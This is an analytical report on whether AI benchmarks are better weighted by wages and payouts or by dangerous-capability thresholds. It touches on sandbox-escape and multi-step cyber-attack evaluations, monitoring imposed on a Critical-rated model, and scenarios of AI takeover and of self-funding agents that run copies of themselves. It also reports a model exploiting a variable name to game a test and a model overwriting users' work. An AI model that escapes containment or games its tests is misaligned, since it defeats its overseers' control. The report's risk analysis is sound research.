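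Pay differences between countries can have a large effect on a benchmark score. Suppose a benchmark contains ten websites built in India for $200 each and ten architectural drawings made in the United States for $600 each, and every project took the same amount of time. An agent that completes eight websites and two drawings has done 50% of the projects but earned 35% of the money. If Americans had built the websites for $600 each, the agent would have earned 50%.

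Payout weights can be defended on the grounds that 35% is correct as a measure of costs. A client who can get a website built in India for $200 saves at most $200 by using AI, whatever an American would have charged. The 35% figure is wrong only as a measure of how much work the agent did or how useful the results are.

The distortion is also smaller for remote work than for most other work. Differences in remote wages between countries are about a fifth as large as differences in GDP per person. A benchmark designer can remove most of the remaining distortion by pricing every task at one country's rates, as GDPval does with US wages.

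Scarcity and bargaining still affect wages within a country. Lawyers' pay, for instance, partly reflects rules about who may practice law. A wage bill is also an incomplete guide to what AI would take over. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans (2026) models workers who choose to do more of the tasks they enjoy, so two jobs with the same payroll can differ in both hours and mix of tasks.

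### Prices fall once AI can do the work

Even a price that measured value perfectly would go out of date. In a hypothetical market, clients buy only translations and contract negotiations. AI learns to translate but not to negotiate, and the price of a translation falls by 90%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Translations | 100 at $100 | 500 at $10 |
| Negotiations | 100 at $100 | 100 at $100 |
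| Total spending | $20,000 | $15,000 |

Clients are getting more and spending less. To say how much more, a statistician has to value both years' purchases at the same prices. A Laspeyres index uses the old prices and a Paasche index uses the new ones. With p for prices, q for quantities, and 0 and 1 for the two years,

Laspeyres = Σ p₀q₁ / Σ p₀q₀ = 60,000 / 20,000 = 3.0

Paasche = Σ p₁q₁ / Σ p₁q₀ = 15,000 / 11,000 ≈ 1.36

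Output has therefore grown by 200% at the old prices and by 36% at the new ones. The gap is this wide because clients buy much more of the task that became cheap.

Measured growth in US output also depends on which year's prices are used, because computers have become so much cheaper. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that output grew by 4.5% in 1998 at 1995 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. At 1970 prices, the computers produced in 1998 dominate total output.

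A benchmark with one translation and one negotiation has the same problem. An AI system that can only translate scores 50% if the weights stay fixed at the old prices. Repricing lowers its score to 9%, because the translation now accounts for $10 of $110, even though the system's abilities haven't changed. Updating the wage bills from OEWS every year could have a similar effect if AI reduced translators' pay or the number of translators.

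According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Weighting by that share would have made computing count for less over a period when computers took on far more work.

The 400 extra translations are each worth between $10 and $100 to clients, who buy them at the new price of $10 but didn't at the old price of $100. If demand rises steadily as the price falls, their average value is $55, which neither price measures. After paying $10 each, clients then gain $18,000 on these translations and $9,000 on the 100 they would have bought anyway. Autoflation, which prices a fixed list of old projects, would count only the $9,000.

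Government statisticians deal with changing prices by updating the weights continually. Since 1996, the US has measured growth with a Fisher index, the square root of the product of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes, and has linked each year's growth to the next. In the example, the Fisher index is about 2.02. *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (Jones 2002) describes an economy that spends half its income on computers and half on oranges, and produces 10% more computers every year but no more oranges. Measured growth stays at 5% with linked yearly weights, but with fixed prices it rises towards 10% as computers make up more of the total.

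Whelan and Jones both stress that the parts of a linked series no longer add up to the total. A linked benchmark series could therefore show how fast AI was improving, but not what share of the work it could do.

For that purpose, a fixed bundle with a stated year is the better choice. The claim "AI can do 50% of the work that clients paid for in 2025, at 2025 prices" is clear, and later price changes don't affect it. But it doesn't measure the value of everything people will do with AI once the work is cheap.

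### When tasks depend on one another

A consulting firm has nine analysts and one auditor, all fully busy and paid the same. Each report takes nine hours of analysis and one hour of auditing. If AI takes over all the analysis at no cost, it has automated 90% of the wage bill, and the firm can produce the same number of reports with a tenth of the staff. With its existing staff, the firm could produce ten times as many reports, but only if the analysts learn to audit. Otherwise output stays the same, because the auditor can still check only one report an hour.

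Economists describe production of this kind with the formula

Y = [Σ α(i) × y(i)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where Y is total output, y(i) is the amount of task i that gets done, α(i) is the task's importance, and the α(i) sum to one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Tasks are complements when σ is below 1. As σ approaches zero, the slowest step alone determines output, as in the consulting firm.

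Take ten equally important tasks, each with α = 0.1 and y = 1, so that Y = 1. Let AI do unlimited amounts of nine of them while the tenth stays the same. If σ is 0.3, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the terms for the nine automated tasks shrink to zero and leave

Y = 0.1^(−0.3/0.7) ≈ 2.7

Output rises to 2.7 times its old level, although AI now does 90% of the work in unlimited amounts. In general, if the automated tasks had a share s of total cost, output grows by a factor of

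(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti derive this result and apply it to software, which makes up about 2% of US GDP, and to cognitive work, which they put at about a third:

| Share automated | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.002 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.05 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

The result depends heavily on σ, especially when AI can do most of the work. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, mainly because studies of how easily capital replaces labor usually find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model σ can't exceed the value those studies measure. They also cite the falling income share of computers, which a low σ would produce. But the studies cover past machines, and nobody has measured σ for the tasks AI agents do.

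Hulten's theorem holds when tasks depend on one another, but only for small changes. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* also simulates larger changes over time. If automation continues at its historical pace, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists expect so much less from AI than AI researchers do largely because of the importance they attach to bottlenecks.

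*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

The best defense of wage-bill weights is that workers can switch tasks. The factor of 2.7 assumes that the people who did the nine automated tasks contribute nothing to the tenth. If they could all switch to that task and do it equally well, ten times as many people would be doing it, and output would rise another tenfold, to 27 times its old level. The consulting firm would produce ten times as many reports once its analysts had become auditors. How much of this gain is achievable depends on how long retraining takes and whether people can do the remaining work at all, and a wage bill doesn't measure either.

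Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study a similar adjustment within a single job. In their model the qualities of the tasks multiply, so a worker who does nine tasks perfectly and the tenth at half quality produces something half as good. An equally weighted average would score that worker at 95%. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, illustrates this with a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better, which can raise the worker's income. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that adding up the tasks AI can do overstates how many workers it will displace.

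Scoring each step separately may also be wrong. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models firms that hand AI several adjacent steps at once. A firm might leave a step to AI that a person would do better, because passing the work back and forth would cost the firm more than the loss in quality. The gains from better AI are therefore uneven, since an improvement in one step may achieve little until it lets a firm automate a whole run of steps.

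Anthropic tested how much this matters for its own productivity estimate in January 2026. It used the formula for complementary tasks within each occupation, then added up the occupations by wages as before. With σ at 0.5, the extra growth in labor productivity fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to between 0.7 and 0.9, or between 0.6 and 0.8 after allowing for tasks at which Claude fails. With σ at 1.5, where people can easily do more of whatever AI speeds up, the estimate rose to between 2.2 and 2.6 before allowing for those failures. Simply adding up tasks by wages could therefore overstate or understate the gain.

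Benchmarks that score whole projects avoid part of the problem. An agent in the Remote Labor Index gets nothing for a video with perfect animation and unusable sound, so its score already reflects bottlenecks inside a project, but not those between projects. For example, a client may be unable to use ten times as many advertisements if its factory can't make more of the product.

A designer could also use the same formula, instead of a weighted average, to combine success rates. For two equally important tasks with success rates of 90% and 10%, the average is 50%, while the formula with σ at 0.5 gives 18%. But the 18% would measure output only if no human took over when the agent failed, and in most jobs someone would.

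The bottlenecks may also lie outside the benchmark. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that task or the extra output from doing a little more of it. In the paper's model, some work remains for humans even with unlimited computing power if at least one essential physical task can't be automated. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out physical work, so an agent could score 100% on both while the tasks that limit output remained unautomated.

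### Unpaid work and harmful work

Unpaid work, such as caring for a parent at home, volunteering at a food bank or maintaining free software, gets no weight from wages or payouts. The weight of care depends on how a family arranges it. A carer employed by an agency adds to the wage bill, but a daughter who gives the same care doesn't. Neither does a carer the family employs directly, because OEWS omits household workers.

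Economists usually value unpaid work either at what a paid worker would charge for it or at what the unpaid person could earn elsewhere. Suppose the imaginary economy of programmers, clerks and a security researcher also has twenty full-time unpaid carers, and that AI can do none of their work. If paid carers would charge $40,000 a year each, the same as a clerk's pay, the care is worth $800,000 a year, and including it lowers the wage-bill score from 64.0% to 52.5%. If the unpaid carers could all have earned $150,000 as programmers, the care is worth $3 million a year and the score falls to 35.1%. Either value is better than zero, but the choice between them changes the score by 17.4 percentage points, more than the 11.5 points from including the care at a clerk's pay.

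The premise that AI's work is worth as much as a person's is also weakest here. A translation is equally useful whoever produces it, but a volunteer's weekly visit to a lonely person may lose most of its value if software replaces the visitor.

Other work has a price but harms people outside the deal. A business might pay $200 for fake reviews that lead customers to waste $1,000 on bad products. The work's net value is −$800, but payout weighting would credit an agent with $200 for doing it. Less obviously, two companies may each pay lawyers $100,000 to fight over the same patent. If AI helps both sides equally, they may produce twice as many arguments and get the same verdict.

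Supporters of dollar weights can answer that GDP has the same gaps and is still useful. It leaves out most unpaid services and counts harmful services at their market price, but readers know not to treat it as a measure of well-being. A wage-bill score can be useful in the same limited way, as an estimate of how much paid work AI can do.

Someone who wants to include harm can also put a price on it. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses that figure to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Wages and payouts don't include that amount. Subtracting such costs from a task's price could make the task's weight negative, so an agent's total would fall when it learned to do the task. Gains from ordinary office work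 could still offset that loss, so a designer would do better to report the harm separately.

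## The case that risk depends on a few capabilities, not on a dollar total

An AI system that could shut down a power grid would be dangerous even if it were useless at accounting, law and customer service, because an attacker would use only the ability that worked. On this view, risk depends on the system's best result among the dangerous abilities, or on whether any of them has passed the level at which serious harm becomes possible. A low average across all tasks does not make the system safe.

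Let s(j) be the system's success at dangerous ability j, and t(j) the level at which that ability becomes a serious danger. The system is a concern if

s(j) ≥ t(j) for at least one j

Suppose system A passes 30% of the tests for each of three potentially dangerous abilities, while system B passes 90% of the tests for one and none for the other two. Both average 30%, but if each ability becomes dangerous at 80%, only B is a concern.

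### What the safety frameworks name

Large AI companies have built their safety rules around tests of this kind. A capability threshold is a named ability which, once a model has it, obliges its developer to add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means AI speeding up AI research. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold, which OpenAI summarizes roughly as follows:

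| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices create known threats | Lets experts develop new threats of the most dangerous class, or automates the whole process |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks, or the discovery and use of software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws, or devises new kinds of attack, without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Equals a strong mid-career assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Automates AI research completely, or makes it about five times as fast |

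None of these definitions mentions wages or economic output. The self-improvement threshold does refer to a job, but only at one company. Dollars appear in the framework's definition of severe harm, which covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Those dollars are victims' losses, which have no fixed relation to what anyone earned for similar work.

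The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was similar. It set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research, and it listed cyberattacks as a capability to investigate, without a formal threshold. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered the same weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. The companies chose different capabilities, but none set a threshold based on the share of the economy that AI could automate.

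The safeguards also differ by ability. According to the online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in any area requires security controls. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against misuse before release, and in cybersecurity it probably has to guard against the model's own misbehavior in large-scale internal use. A company could not tell from an average alone which of these safeguards to add.

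OpenAI's two most recent ratings show that dangerous abilities can change separately. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated those models High in biology and cybersecurity but not in self-improvement. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, making it the company's first model at that level. On a test of breaking through software meant to contain untrusted programs, Astra beat 10 of 22 targets, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the earlier models. On a biology test of predicting how well modified virus shells would assemble, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529, both below OpenAI's indicator for concern of 0.600. An average of the two areas would have risen without showing that the danger had grown mainly in cybersecurity.

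That one rating had large consequences. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company decided on August 7 that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and then required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of Astra and partly because of a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

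### Three occupations in the labor statistics

US labor statistics have no category for cyberattacks or bioweapons, but three occupations require abilities fairly close to those the frameworks name. The table uses round figures based on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2024 data for each occupation and compares them with the Bureau's May 2025 totals of 155.5 million jobs and about $10.85 trillion in pay.

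| Occupation | Workers | Average pay | Wage bill | Share of employment | Share of wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 180,000 | $130,000 | $23.4 billion | 0.12% | 0.22% |
| Computer and information research scientists | 40,000 | $150,000 | $6.0 billion | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| Microbiologists | 20,000 | $90,000 | $1.8 billion | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| **All three** | 240,000 | $130,000 | $31.2 billion | 0.15% | 0.29% |

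If AI went from 0% to 100% in all three occupations and nothing else changed, a wage-weighted score for the whole economy would rise by 0.29 points, for example from 50.00% to 50.29%. An employment-weighted score would rise by 0.15 points. Even if the three wage bills were really 20% larger, the wage-weighted score would rise by only 0.35 points. Raising AI's success rate in general and operations management by 6.6 points would also raise the wage-weighted score by 0.29 points.

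Sampling error would hide a change this small. With equal weighting, the standard error of a score on GDPval's public tasks is about 3.4 points, more than ten times the change.

Readers can also infer almost nothing about the three occupations from the score alone unless it is extremely high or low. If a group of occupations has a share w of the total weight, any score between w and 1 − w is consistent with both complete failure and complete success in that group. Here w is 0.29%, so this applies to any wage-weighted score from 0.29% to 99.71%. A model that does well at most office work is probably good at some of these jobs too, but that inference rests on how AI systems tend to improve, and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it.

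Dropping the wage weights doesn't solve the problem. If a benchmark covered all 830 or so occupations in OEWS and counted them equally, the three together would have 0.36% of the weight, hardly more than they get when weighted by wage bill. Whichever weights the designer picks, the three count for little mainly because the benchmark averages over so many kinds of work.

A benchmark that covers fewer occupations may omit these three, and GDPval's 44 occupations include none of them. The combined pay of information security analysts is about a fifth of what an occupation needed to be included in GDPval under professional services.

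Job titles are only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities. Most information security analysts defend their employer's network, and many never write an attack. Many microbiologists test food or water. People whom the statistics count as software developers or data scientists probably do much of the research at AI companies. A system might be able to do nearly all the work in these jobs but not build a weapon, or it might be able to help with a weapon but fail at most of the work.

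Better categories probably wouldn't change the result, though. Adding every software developer in the country, whose wages total $239 billion in GDPval, brings the group to only 2.5% of the wage bill. Narrower categories would lower the share. If a tenth of the work in the three jobs requires a dangerous ability, mastering that tenth adds 0.03 points.

### Chains of steps and repeated attempts

Averages can also mislead within a single dangerous area, because an attack usually takes many steps and failing at one can stop it. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI likewise describes severe harm as a chain of steps and its safeguards as barriers along that chain.

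The UK's AI Security Institute tested two models on a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts and the earlier GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, the success rate per step would be

0.2^(1/32) ≈ 95.1% for GPT-5.5

0.7^(1/32) ≈ 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol

An average over steps would have risen by less than four points while the chance of a complete attack more than tripled. Real steps vary in difficulty, and ten attempts is a small sample, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on either.

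A single missing step can also separate one threshold from the next. In testing, GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and build pieces of attacks, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. OpenAI then asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser. Experts were present but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release. That took another 12 hours.

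The number of attempts matters too. An employer who pays for each attempt cares how often an agent succeeds on average. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. If an agent succeeds 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts is

1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72%

Safety tests often count a task as solved if any of several attempts works. In April 2025, OpenAI gave its o3 model 12 attempts at each hacking challenge, and o3 solved 59% of the professional-level ones at least once. OpenAI also tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, trained to comply even with unsafe requests, because an attacker may find a way around the released version's refusals. GDPval instead averages its repeated runs, which suits measuring ordinary use.

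Real attackers can't keep retrying without consequences. A failed intrusion can alert the defenders, and AI companies can ban an account that keeps asking for help with a weapon. OpenAI relies on such bans in biology, where it expects an attacker would need a lot of tailored troubleshooting. The best result over many attempts is therefore a cautious estimate that can overstate the danger.

### SWE-Lancer as evidence about risk

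SWE-Lancer was one of six tests of "model autonomy" in OpenAI's deep research system card of February 2025. A model that can fix unfamiliar software without help has some of the skills needed to improve AI systems or to act independently, so including SWE-Lancer was reasonable.

OpenAI rated the model Medium for autonomy and singled out its results on SWE-bench Verified, which weights all its open-source code repairs equally. It withheld a High rating because the model did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research, so SWE-Lancer doesn't appear to have decided the rating.

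OpenAI used SWE-Lancer as one of five tests of self-improvement in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. It reported the results in both tasks and dollars but didn't name a dollar amount that would count as High. OpenAI decided that neither model was High because both had weak results on the more realistic and open-ended tests as a group.

The dollar figures would have been a poor guide to AI research ability. In the April results, which OpenAI later corrected, the older model o1 earned $137,125 from the managerial tasks alone, where a model picks the best of several proposals. The launch version of o4-mini earned about half as much from the managerial and engineering tasks combined ($14,250 and $56,375 respectively). Yet on PaperBench, which tests whether models can reproduce published AI research from scratch, o4-mini scored 24% and o1 23%. OpenAI found that o4-mini often misidentified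 the cause of a bug and so chose the wrong proposal. This is a weakness, but the size of the gap in dollars depends on what clients paid for those repairs, and clients pay more for a bigger feature whether or not building it resembles AI research.

OpenAI's 2026 system cards use five other tests of self-improvement, none of them scored in dollars:

| Test | What the model does | What the score measures |
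|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Finds faults in OpenAI's own experiments | Share of 41 problems solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Writes fast low-level code for OpenAI's hardware | Correctness and speed |
| NanoGPT | Speeds up the training of a small language model | Share of training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improves a small model that has had only basic training | Share of the gap to a finished version that it closes |
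| MLE-Bench Revised | Enters machine-learning competitions | Rank among strong reference solutions |

OpenAI introduced this set with GPT-5.6 because models had nearly reached the maximum score on one older test and another contained problems that couldn't be solved under test conditions. It didn't say why the set doesn't include SWE-Lancer.

Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, solving 32 of the 41 problems. OpenAI said this was below its indicator for High but didn't give the indicator's value. The problems took experienced researchers anywhere from hours to days, but the test counts them equally, so it has a weighting problem too. This would matter for risk if the nine unsolved problems were the ones that hold up research most. Weighting the problems by the researchers' time might help, but adding their salaries would make little difference, since people who do similar work at the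 same company probably earn similar amounts.

### Errors that cost more than the task

Wages and payouts also don't measure how bad a failure is. Professionals who rated the severity of GPT-5's failures on GDPval called about 3% of them catastrophic. GDPval's main score counts a catastrophic failure the same as a report slightly worse than the human's. A payout-weighted score does too, because the agent earns nothing in either case.

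Under GDPval's cost formula, having GPT-5 try each task first, with a professional reviewing the result, saves about $54 per task. If GPT-5 fails on 61% of tasks and 3% of those failures are catastrophic, it fails catastrophically on about 1.8% of all tasks. The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every one. If the reviewer missed them all, an average cost of about $3,000 per failure would cancel the savings. If the reviewer caught nine out of ten, the break-even cost would be about $30,000 per missed failure, which a serious legal or medical mistake could easily exceed.

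Two models can have the same success rate and do different amounts of damage. OpenAI tested whether its models could finish difficult coding tasks without overwriting changes that the user had made. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both succeeded 44% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol overwrote data in 17% of cases, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5.

A benchmark could subtract a penalty for damage:

net score = success rate − k × catastrophic error rate

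where k is the number of successes needed to make up for one catastrophe. Suppose model A succeeds on 45% of tasks and makes catastrophic errors on 3%, and model B succeeds on 40% and makes them on 1%. B is the better choice if k is above 2.5. The right value of k varies by occupation, because a catastrophic error in a hospital can cost far more than one in an advertising agency. Neither job's wages show the difference.

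### Weights based on harm

The same idea can apply to abilities instead of errors. For each dangerous ability j, a designer could estimate the damage its use would do and the probability that someone would use it, then multiply the two to get a harm weight h(j). The total, Σ h(j) × s(j), has the same form as a wage-weighted score.

TakeOverBench, a website by the campaign groups Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, selects its tests by potential harm instead of economic size. It tracks benchmark results for nine dangerous abilities, including cyberattacks, deception, acquiring weapons and AI development, which come from a 2023 paper on evaluating models for extreme risks. It also describes scenarios in which AI takes control from people, and shows which abilities each one needs. The scenarios improve on a plain average because they allow for chains of steps. However, someone has to decide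 which scenarios are plausible and which existing benchmarks represent abilities as vague as political strategy.

Expert ratings could supply the weights, but experts disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong track record put it at 0.38%.

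Experts who disagree about the relative danger of different abilities can give the same model different scores. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of cyberattack tests, 20% of biology tests and 50% of AI research tests. An expert who weights these categories at 60%, 30% and 10% gives the model a score of 65%. An expert who thinks AI research is the main danger and weights them at 10%, 30% and 60% gives it 45%. No record of catastrophes caused by AI is long enough to show which expert is right.

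The main objection to harm weights is that designers could exaggerate a danger that especially concerns them, or a company could play down a dangerous capability its model has just acquired. Wage weights come from survey data, so anyone can download OEWS, repeat the calculation and get the same weights, and a company that dislikes its score can't dispute the wage figures.

Thresholds are open to some of the same criticism. OpenAI set the indicators for three new biology tests using internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said that setting them was difficult. Even the Critical rating for Astra involved judgment. OpenAI's experts saw the model break into hardened software, but Irregular, a security company that also tested it, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The tests can also be flawed. OpenAI retired another biology test partly because some versions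 of the model had inferred from a variable's name that each question had a single right answer.

Wages are easier to measure, as the objection says, but their accuracy doesn't carry over to harm, so using them as risk weights also requires a judgment about harm. Under those weights, complete mastery of all three occupations in the table counts for no more than 6.6 points in management, which few people on either side of the dispute about AI risk would accept.

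Thresholds also require fewer disputed judgments than harm weights do. Setting one for cyberattacks means deciding how much ability is too much. That is hard, but it doesn't require deciding how many cyberattacks are as bad as a pandemic, as a harm-weighted total does.

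## The case that economic weights do bear on some risks

AI can also cause harm by doing ordinary work well. If it replaces clerks, for example, the harm grows with the number replaced, and no test of hacking ability would detect it. Headcounts and wages are relevant data for harms like this. How the harm comes about determines which of them to use and whether to add up the results.

### Job loss

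Job losses add up across occupations:

jobs lost = Σ N(d) × a(d)

Here N(d) is the number of workers in occupation d, and a(d) is the share of them whom employers replace with AI. Dividing by the total number of workers gives the average of a(d) weighted by employment. Replacing N(d) with the occupation's wage bill gives lost income instead, and replacing it with the income tax its workers pay gives lost tax revenue.

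The three answers can differ a lot. Suppose employers in the imaginary economy of ten programmers, fifty clerks and one security researcher cut jobs in proportion to AI's success rates of 80%, 50% and 90% respectively. Then 55.6% of workers lose their jobs and 64.0% of all pay disappears. If the government taxes clerks at 10% and everyone else at 30%, it loses 72.0% of its income tax revenue while more people need benefits.

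Mass unemployment could also lead to worse harms. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, suggests that such unemployment might destabilize a political system and end in a lasting totalitarian regime. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how AI could push people out of paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. Much of the work to reduce that risk has to happen after a model's release, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

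An employment-weighted benchmark score is still only a rough guide to job loss, because it measures whether AI can do the tasks, while job loss depends on what employers decide. Gans and Goldfarb's work on jobs with interdependent tasks suggests that such a score would overstate displacement. A national total also doesn't show how concentrated the losses are. Losing a hundred thousand jobs across a country over ten years is probably much less destabilizing than losing the same number in one region in one year. Regional headcounts and yearly results would distinguish the two cases.

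### Gradual disempowerment

Firms and governments take account of what people want partly because they need people's work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove this need step by step, without any AI system seizing power or even becoming suddenly more capable. People can influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence institutions without trying, because an economy or a state that neglected its workers too badly would stop functioning. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

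The wage bill is a reasonable measure of the economic part of this influence. Labor has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. Firms produce what workers want because workers spend their wages on it. If AI took over 64% of the wage bill, with the money going to its owners and total output unchanged, labor's share of GDP would fall from 60% to 21.6%. Employment shares would be less suitable, since people's influence as customers and taxpayers depends on how much they earn.

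Replacing people's lost income would not necessarily restore their economic influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people live well on government payments or investments while their say in economic decisions shrinks. GDP could grow quickly throughout. A wage-bill score would still reflect the change, because it measures how much paid work no longer needs people, whatever they live on afterwards.

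Taxes connect the wage bill to politics. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. Governments of "rentier states", which get much of their revenue from outside sources such as oil, tend to depend less on their citizens and act more independently of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect.

Governments also need people to carry out their orders. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an army can overthrow a ruler or stand aside while others do. Officials use their own judgment when they apply the law. This power has little to do with pay. OEWS doesn't count soldiers, so a wage-bill score based on it would stay the same if an army replaced every soldier with a machine.

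One way to include these groups is to ask how far a government could manage without people in each of its essential functions. Suppose AI could replace 90% of the tax revenue that now comes from workers, 70% of administration and 20% of the security forces. The average is 60%. But if soldiers and police could still stop the government by refusing to work, the lowest figure, 20%, would better describe how far it could manage without people.

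That may be too optimistic, because soldiers might use their veto only for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues point out that rentier governments can use their wealth to keep the army and other elites loyal. For citizens whose only influence over the government is the tax they pay, the 90% matters more than the 20%. Reporting the functions separately would be better than choosing one of these totals.

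*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Yearly wage-bill scores would provide some evidence on that assumption. If progress stalled when AI could do half of all paid work, firms and governments would still need people for the other half. But a score measures what AI could do, and people lose influence only when institutions stop relying on them. Labor's share of GDP and the share of tax revenue that comes from wages measure that reliance more directly than any benchmark.

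### Earning money in a real market

An AI system that could pay for its own computing power could keep running without its developer's support, and rent more machines to run copies of itself. The relevant quantity is

net earnings = payments received − refunds − running costs − other spending

Payout-weighted scores resemble this formula but leave out most of it. The Remote Labor Index's $143,991 is the total cost of the human work, with nothing deducted, though Mazeika and colleagues call it the profit from completing every project. If Claude Fable 5.2's success is unrelated to price, its completed projects are worth about $59,400. Attempting all 240 projects at $150 each would cost $36,000, leaving $23,400.

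Even this lower figure assumes that 99 clients would hire the agent. On a freelance website, it would have to pass identity checks, outbid other freelancers for each job and answer the client's questions. If thousands of copies of the agent offered the same service, the price would fall. Past payouts to people therefore don't show what clients would pay an agent.

In one small experiment, an AI agent was held back more by a lack of buyers than by a lack of skill. *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, a funding request on Manifund from an individual in Poland, describes an agent that had a server, about $21.50 in digital currency and instructions to cover its own costs. It submitted work for 50 bounties, which are rewards for completing publicly posted tasks. Nobody rejected any of its submissions, and two won first place, one of them against 128 people. After a month the agent had earned $1.11,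 while its server cost roughly $300. The developer also counted 15,155 listings on a network where agents sell services to one another. Their combined sales were about $32,000 in 30 days, and the median listing earned two cents a month. As the developer says, one agent can't settle whether agents in general can support themselves.

### Agents that run businesses

Larger experiments have put agents in charge of whole businesses. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), versions of Claude ran small shops in the company's offices with help from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents. Andon Labs later gave an agent built on Google's Gemini a café to run in Stockholm, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

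Bottleneck Labs, another testing company, ran two trials with fewer constraints. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, one agent had an existing phone app to promote. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents had to think of a business themselves. Most recently, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had three models start five businesses each. Faisal (2026) gives the benchmark's rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

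| Experiment | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, second phase | Office shops with Anthropic staff as customers | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Stockholm café, first month | $21,000 and human baristas | $5,700 in sales, over $16,000 spent |
| Bottleneck Labs, one agent | A phone app with 61 users, $350, 24 hours | Five more users, no new revenue, $99.50 spent |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | $300 each, up to 72 hours | No revenue from customers, $360 spent, plus about $2,800 to run the models |
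| Make Me a Million-Bench | $1,000 for each of 15 businesses, 77 hours | 12 sales, every business lost money, $2,742 lost in total |

Only the office shops became profitable, and they had unusual advantages. Their customers worked in the same building, and people stocked the shelves and checked the agent's purchases in advance. Anthropic found that making the agent look up prices and delivery times before quoting them helped a lot. Staff still had to rescue it from bad deals. At one point it was ready to agree to buy and sell onions at a price fixed months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

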